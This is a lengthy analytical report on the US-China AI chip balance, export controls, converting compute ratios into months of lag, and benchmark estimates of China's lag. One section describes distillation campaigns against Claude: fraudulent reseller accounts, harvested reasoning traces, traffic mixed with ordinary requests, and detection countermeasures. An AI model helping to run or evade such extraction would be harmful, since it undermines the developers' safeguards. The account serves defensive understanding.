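Estimating the shortage requires adding China's other sources of chips to its domestic production and comparing the total with American supply. The balance below does this for 2026.

- **Chinese-made chips.** If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 80% of domestic output, the total is 1.1 million. The low case uses McGuire's middle forecast of a million Ascends, half of them 910Cs. The high case sets Huawei at 6% of Nvidia's output.
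- **Licensed chips.** Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s appears in all three cases.
- **Diverted chips.** Epoch AI's smuggling estimates end in 2025, so the balance reuses the median and range for that year.
- **Rented chips.** ChinaTalk estimates about a million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Some of these chips were already in use before 2026, so counting them all makes China's position look better than it is.
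- **American supply.** Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents rise to 31 million if Google's own chips add another third, as McGuire estimated for 2025. American cloud companies own about 80% of the world's stock, and the same share of the new chips is 25 million.

| H100-equivalents | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | 810,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Licensed | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
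| Diverted | 190,000 | 480,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Rented | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total for China | 1.6 million | 2.6 million | 4.8 million |
| American supply | 25 million | 25 million | 25 million |
| American advantage | 15 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The American figure is uncertain too. Counting only Nvidia's chips reduces it to 18 million and the middle ratio to 7 to 1, while adding chips from AMD and Amazon would raise both.

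The ratio depends even more on what counts as China's supply. With domestic chips alone, the middle ratio would be 23 to 1. The Institute for Progress estimated 31 to 1 for 2026, assuming no American exports and no smuggling. It also calculated that selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would bring the ratio below 4 to 1. Without the rented chips, the middle ratio would be about 15 to 1. On these figures, the November 2026 rule on rentals could raise the ratio to that level at most, and only if it ended all rentals and Chinese companies found no replacements.

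Licensed sales could have made the largest difference. If Nvidia had delivered the two million H200s that Chinese buyers reportedly ordered, the Chinese total would have been 4.6 million and the ratio would have been a little over 5 to 1. If those H200s had also delayed B200s for American buyers at the rate the Institute for Progress calculated, the ratio would have dropped below 5 to 1.

A count of all installed chips gives a smaller American advantage. ChinaTalk estimated earlier in 2026 that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, against about 16 million owned by American cloud companies, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1. Since the ratio for 2026 is higher in the middle case, the gap in installed compute is probably growing.

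ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a study by the Institute for Progress, gives China's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October. This roughly matches the 4.4 million obtained by adding the middle case's new chips, excluding rented ones, to ChinaTalk's count. The same study put the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1.

Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) provides the other check, an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the government counted 16-bit operations, the total equals 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. If it counted 8-bit operations, the total equals only 800,000 H100s.

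These ratios don't measure how well either side can combine its chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, argued that China could use four or ten times as many weaker chips, because AI calculations run in parallel. Huawei is taking this approach with its planned systems of 8,192 Ascend chips. It can work for a favoured project, but Huawei cannot close the overall gap this way because it makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Estimating how many months of delay such a shortage causes requires a separate calculation.

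### Whether the controls are building a rival

Critics of the controls say that, whatever delay they cause, keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected market and speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency. China had promoted its chip industry since 2014 with an estimated $150 billion of public money, but Chinese customers still preferred foreign products. CSIS argues that fear of being cut off finally gave them a reason to buy Chinese products.

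The clearest evidence concerns chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. This shows that factories changed suppliers, but not that Chinese machines can make advanced AI chips, and CSIS itself thinks the gains probably come from older kinds of chip.

CSIS cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese products will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Later reports suggest the forecast was about right. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had passed 50%. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures for the first half of the year from IDC, another research firm. According to *Nvidia's AI chip sales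 in China stall* (2026), Huang has said that Nvidia's share was about 95% before the controls, though he has an interest in portraying the loss as large.

Domestic companies gained market share both because they sold more and because foreign companies sold less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That is a fall of about 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which replaced about half of Nvidia's lost units.

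IDC's shares also don't adjust for chip performance, and IDC did not say which products Nvidia sold. At the average performance per chip for 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if all were H20s, far fewer than Huawei's, but would provide twice Huawei's computing power if all were H200s. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 imported H200s suggests that most of Nvidia's chips were other models or arrived without a licence.

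Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. The Asia Society commentary argues that the controls did not create this aim but forced Chinese companies to use inferior products at a critical time. The dates support the point about China's aim, but they do not rebut CSIS's claim that the controls changed customers' behaviour rather than the government's goals.

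The defenders' other argument is that Huawei is falling further behind. In December 2025, McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He also calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. One of those assumptions, that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, later became Epoch AI's central estimate, so his ratio has held up better than his view of Huawei's likely output.

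These figures measure Huawei against Nvidia. Huawei's own production nearly doubled in 2026, even as the gap between them grew. The 2027 figures rest on company plans, which change, and Huawei has since brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the faster schedule and still projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

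Part of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. A ban on selling Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, while the restrictions on lithography machines, HBM and orders at TSMC limit what it can sell them. The argument that controls build a rival is therefore stronger against the rules on finished chips than against the other restrictions. Without those other restrictions, Huawei could have had its processors made at TSMC and bought South Korean memory, and it would probably be a stronger competitor.

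Sales of the H200 were a partial test of both positions. If American restrictions were what mainly protected Huawei's market, lifting them should have brought Nvidia's customers back. But by the time Washington allowed the sales, Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips, and few H200s arrived. The Chinese government now protects Huawei's market itself. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. The sales figures are consistent with both sides' explanations, since critics can say that the controls provoked this policy and were relaxed too late, and defenders can say that Beijing would have favoured Huawei anyway once its chips were good enough.

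McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That is less convincing now that few H200s have been delivered almost a year after Washington approved them. His warning about quantity is easier to defend. He estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. Even the two million on order would have been almost twice the domestic output in the middle case.

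In the short term, such sales would probably take little business from Huawei, because a memory shortage limits its output more than weak demand does. Most H200s would add to China's compute instead of replacing Ascends. The sales would affect Huawei later, if Chinese developers kept writing their software for Nvidia chips and investors saw less reason to fund new memory and chip factories. Allowing H200 sales in order to slow Huawei would therefore ease China's present shortage in return for an uncertain effect on Chinese production several years from now.

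## Converting a chip shortage into months of lag

A tenfold advantage in chips probably amounts to less than a year of progress, because the leader's chips and methods improve so quickly. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips therefore does not need ten times as long to reach the same capability, and it can make up part of the difference by learning from the leader. The conversion from chips to months uses effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the operations doubles its effective compute without adding chips.

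### From a ratio to a number of months

Let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year, and R the leader's advantage over the follower. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. If that was L years ago, the leader has since grown by a factor of G^L, which must equal R. Solving for L gives

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

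With R = 8 and G = 12, the lag is ln(8) / ln(12) = 0.84 years, or about 10 months. If copying the leader's work lets the follower get three times as much out of its chips, R falls to 2.7 and the lag to about 5 months. If the leader's advantage doubles every year instead of staying fixed, the lag grows by ln(2) / ln(12) = 0.28 years, or a little over 3 months, each year.

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the shortage adds the same number of months. Cutting a follower from a half to a quarter of the leader's compute adds as much delay as cutting it from an eighth to a sixteenth. Faster progress also shortens the lag, since the leader needed less time to build the same advantage. A short lag during fast progress can therefore mean as large a capability gap between two models as a long lag during slow progress.

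### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute grows because developers use more chips and because they need fewer operations for the same result. Eli's LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* uses a growth rate of 4.5 times a year for compute. Spending suggests a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling about every two years, Anthropic's compute grows about 5.7 times a year and OpenAI's about 4.2 times.

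The efficiency of methods is harder to measure. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of almost threefold a year. Their estimate covers only pre-training.

A later study covers more recent models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's position on the scale, C, to its training compute:

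C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models of the same generation share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which helped as much as multiplying compute by

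e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is very large. Depending on which Llama generation supplies k, the yearly gain could be anything from 1 (no gain) to 50.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. This guess includes improvements in post-training, which earlier estimates largely missed.

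The table combines these estimates with compute growth of 4.5 times a year and a 10-to-1 American advantage in new chips for 2026, which is the middle estimate. The last column assumes that copying triples what the follower gets from its chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | G | Lag at 10 to 1 | Lag with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 9 | 13 months | 7 months |
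| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 13.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 27 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 45 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 225 | 5 months | 3 months |

The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of 25, but the lags differ by less than a factor of three. An assessor can therefore get a usable estimate of the lag from very poor data on efficiency.

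The 2025 study also supports an estimate of the lag that does not separate chips from methods. Leading models rose 0.55 units a year on the capability scale. With k at 0.168, that equals growth in effective compute of about 26 times a year, so a tenfold compute advantage is equivalent to 8 months of progress. The values of k for individual Llama generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which give 6 to 10 months.

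Some estimates fall outside the ranges in the table. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, which would mean a lag of 14 months. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least compute anyone has used to match a given capability level falls. At 60× a year, a follower whose own compute also grows 4.5-fold a year would be 5 months behind. This estimate probably already includes some gains from copying, so an assessor should not apply a further factor of three.

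### Where the growth estimates can mislead

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient over that period, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Epoch AI suggests that so large a gain could come from the much better data developers now train on, some of it written by other models, and from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

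The second explanation matters for the lag, because a follower with fewer chips gains less from such a method even if it copies the method at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose first author is Gundlach, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. In runs 30 times as large, it was 26 times as efficient. Measured by the compute that LSTMs would have needed, the advantage of the larger run was therefore

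30 × 26 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 124

Another such design change could widen a tenfold gap in chips in the same way. But the evidence comes from very small experiments, the largest of which used about 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the estimate for Kimi K2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that, at small scale, some advances bring little benefit or even make a model worse.

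The formula also assumes smooth progress and instant copying. Even a developer that knew how a new method worked on the day of its release might need about three months for a training run, so a calculated lag of four months would leave one month to work out the method. The developer can save time by adding new post-training to an existing model, but not if the advance lies in pre-training. Very short calculated lags are therefore doubtful for any capability that requires a new base model.

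### What a follower can copy

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive. One way to do so is to copy methods from papers, public remarks and the models themselves. Just knowing that an approach works also spares a follower many failed experiments. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before its makers had published the full details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

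Followers also hire people who have worked for the leaders, but the leaders hire from followers too, and they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for cost of living. The leaders can also read their rivals' papers and study their open-weight models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods and hiring staff make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

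Falling training prices help developers who start later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

The price of using a finished model is falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for about a factor of 3. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* earlier found declines by factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A newer estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, which Stewart reports, is a decline of 47% a quarter over the past three years, or a factor of about 13 a year. At that rate, a customer with a tenth of the budget waits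 about 11 months for the same capability. Cheaper use makes it easier for a follower with few chips to serve customers, though it does not train the follower's next model.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The best-known case of a follower catching up with little compute is the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released the open-weight model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, equal to about 57 days of continuous work. The report assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

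2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000.

The number of hours is believable. V3 has 37 billion active weights and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Doing that in the stated number of hours would require each H800 to sustain about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of its peak speed at 16 bits.

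However, the $5.6 million figure covers little of what it cost to develop the model. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and it uses the price of renting chips rather than the cost of owning a cluster. At $25,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million before any spending on buildings or networks. A 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI calls the figure misleading because it excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly extracted from American models.

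DeepSeek showed that about two thousand fast chips were enough to come close to a leading model within months. It used H800s, which were as fast as H100s and at first legal to export to China. When its R1 model became popular in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. DeepSeek's result is poor evidence for that, since it doesn't show that a developer could do the same without fast chips.

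The formula fits this case fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. At the central growth rate, a tenfold gap gives a lag of 7 months, or 4 months if copying cuts that gap by a factor of three. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer.

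The case weakened the argument that the cost of a single training run would keep followers out. Supporters of the controls now rely more on the arguments that developers need compute to run experiments and serve customers, and that companies like DeepSeek depend on American models for part of their training data.

### How large the distillation campaigns are

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how such campaigns work. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there go through resellers that control large networks of fraudulent accounts. They send huge numbers of similar questions about valuable skills, such as programming, and train their own models on the answers.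 Some ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades.

The table lists the campaigns for which Anthropic has published numbers. The figures for the shorter Alibaba period come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and those for the longer one from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

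| Accused company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures may include some of the same exchanges. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also accused Chinese companies of coordinated campaigns in February.

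At Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, and Alibaba 1.5 trillion over a longer period. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would come to 1.5 billion tokens, so on this evidence Claude's answers were a modest source for DeepSeek and potentially a large one for MiniMax and Alibaba.

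In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the companies probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models for V3 and R1. But several of the twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, came out months after V3 and R1, so data from them could have improved only later versions.

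The agencies also allege that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot launched K3 in July, so the data could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation from its Fable or Mythos class of models.

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge by telling reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese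 government has warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

Anthropic says it traced with high confidence each campaign it disclosed in February to a company, using internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. The numbers still come from a company that competes with the accused developers and supports export controls. They are good evidence that large campaigns took place, but they do not show how much the resulting models improved.

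### How much a follower gains from distillation

The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from developers who have described the process. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult set of science questions, R1 scored 71.5% with 37 billion active weights. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On a mathematics test, the same three models scored 97.3%, 94.3% and 83.9%. The two student models came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in broad scientific knowledge.

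The savings are smaller for a model that has to do well at everything. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. From such cases, Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. A threefold cut, which is within that range, saves a follower about three and a half months at the central growth rate.

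A follower also cannot learn from outputs that the leader's public service refuses to produce. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a reason K3 was much weaker at attacking software than at general tasks, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with such attacks. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on those skills.

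Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because it takes advanced chips to do it at scale. That is only partly convincing. For a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active weights, one pass over 130 billion tokens takes

6 × 32 billion × 130 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²² operations

This is less than 1% of K2's pre-training. The follower needs far more compute to train the base model that learns from the answers. It also needs compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can replace this step.

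### Whether the leaders can stop it

Anthropic has built software to detect typical distillation patterns and shares its findings with other developers and cloud providers. It has also tightened checks on the kinds of account resellers most often abuse, such as education and start-up accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation could also receive altered answers.

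Blocking accounts one at a time does little to stop distillation. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct campaigns.

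The leaders could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. That would cut off the best source of data, but they would give up revenue and legitimate users would lose access to those models. Safeguards may already be having some effect, since one source on Z.AI's delayed flagship model attributed part of the delay to them.

### Why better methods also help the leader

Distillation mostly benefits followers, but most other efficiency gains are also available to the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", where more developers can afford a given capability over time, from a "performance effect", where every developer can do more with the same budget.

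On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, with k at 0.168, a leader with ten times the compute has a model about 0.39 units better, roughly 70% of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Faster improvement in both sides' methods shortens the lag in months but doesn't change this gap.

The leader can lose this advantage where better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves results very little and followers have caught up. Similarly, attackers may only need a model good enough to break into poorly defended networks. But in direct competition, such as automated trading, even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

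If leaders keep their best methods secret, R will be larger than the ratio of chips. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI also expects leaders to gain from using more and better AI systems in their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

### Experiments and customers

Developers spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on the final training run. Even MiniMax and Z.AI, which can copy the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they still need a lot of compute for research. The compute used in a small final run like V3's is therefore a poor estimate of what a company needs to keep releasing competitive models.

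Developing models and serving users require the same chips. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute devotes twice as large a share of it to development, R falls from 10 to 5 and the lag shortens by about two months. But the follower then has fewer chips to serve users, so it earns less money for its next model. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together already earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

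A single company's ratio can also be much worse than the national one. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A start-up with a twentieth of the leader's compute would be more than 9 months behind at the central growth rate, not counting any gain from copying.

Epoch AI thinks that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully compete at the frontier, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that would let them. It does not expect the gap between American and Chinese developers to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

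### What a change in supply is worth

For a particular measure, the useful figure is the change in the lag. If a measure raises the leader's advantage from R₁ to R₂, it adds

ln(R₂ / R₁) / ln(G) years

The gain from copying cancels out as long as it is the same before and after. The table applies this to the 2026 supply estimates, with efficiency gains ranging from 50-fold down to 2-fold a year.

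| Change | Leader's advantage | Effect on the lag, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose all rented chips and find no replacements | 10 to 15 | 1.3 months longer | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| China has only its own chips | 10 to 23 | 2.6 months longer | 1.8 to 4.5 |
| Nvidia delivers the two million H200s on order | 10 to 5 | 2.2 months shorter | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| American companies stop all distillation worth a factor of three | 3.3 to 10 | 3.5 months longer | 2.4 to 6.0 |

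Under these assumptions, stopping distillation would delay followers more than taking away every rented chip, although nobody has shown that either is possible. The effects would also take time to appear, because the ratios describe only one year's new chips and developers can keep using the ones they already have.

A company that rents most of its compute could fall further behind than the national average. If a start-up lost four-fifths of its chips, the leader's compute advantage over it would grow fivefold, which would add about 5 months to its lag at the central rate. Moonshot reportedly forecast that a complete cut-off would add at least six months between major releases.

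## Measuring the actual lag and how much of it the chip rules caused

With a tenth of the leader's chips, a follower should trail by about eight months at the central growth rate, or about four if copying triples what it gets from those chips. In tests, the best Chinese models are roughly that far behind. This match lends some support to the formula but does not show that the chip rules caused the lag, because a company short of money or experience would trail too.

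### Reading a lag off a capability index

No single test suits every model, because early models fail almost all of a hard test and recent ones get nearly everything right on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale combining many benchmarks, therefore uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different examinations. As the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each model has one underlying ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. A statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores, so analysts can compare two models that share few tests.

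Epoch AI measures China's lag on each day as the time since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model so far. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. In data from 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

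A daily average of the lag includes the waiting time between Chinese releases. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and an American model had first passed its score 7.1 months earlier. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag dropped to 4.4 months. It then began to grow again by a day each day.

The table shows the lag on release day for some of the Chinese models that set a national record, using the scores Epoch AI had in September 2026. One column measures the lag from the first American model with at least the same score. The other measures it from the date when a straight line through the American record-setters reached that score. This line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

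| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model at that score | Months behind that model | Months behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
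| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

R1's lag of about one month is below the four-month minimum in Epoch AI's earlier comparison, which used older scores. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2's score, for example, has risen from 144.6 to 146.5, a change equal to more than a month and a half of progress at the trend rate.

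All these figures are backward-looking lags, which measure the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A government deciding whether to restrict a new capability needs the forward-looking lag, the time until followers reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimated this lag for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. If the Chinese trend continued, Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The backward-looking lag from the same trend lines was only about six months. The forward-looking figure is less certain because it is a forecast, but anyone who uses the backward-looking lag to predict when followers will catch up may expect them too early.

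### What the US government found

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones. That November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American models.

CAISI's most detailed published estimate concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores and included two that developers could not have trained on: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a set of unpublished abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

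| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 almost matches Opus 4.6 on the public tests but falls well behind on the two unpublished ones. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known tests, or the unpublished tests may happen to require skills the model lacks.

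CAISI's scale, like the ECI, gives each model one ability score. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so the odds differ by a factor of

10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The ECI supports CAISI's estimate for this model. V4 Pro scored 149.2, a level that GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier. But Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0 and was only five months behind. China's lag that April could fairly be put at either eight months or five, depending on which company is used to represent the country.

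Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but was still four to five months behind on the index, contrary to the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after K3's launch. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as one would expect from a larger model by a company that was already improving. In CAISI's preliminary comparison, K3's cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found earlier open-weight models four to seven months behind on a broader set of cyber tests.

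### Why points do not convert neatly into months

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is often used as a substitute for the national one. From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models an average of eight points and four months behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found seven points and three months. The eight points look inconsistent with the four months, because at 14 points a year they should take

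8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse still counts as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

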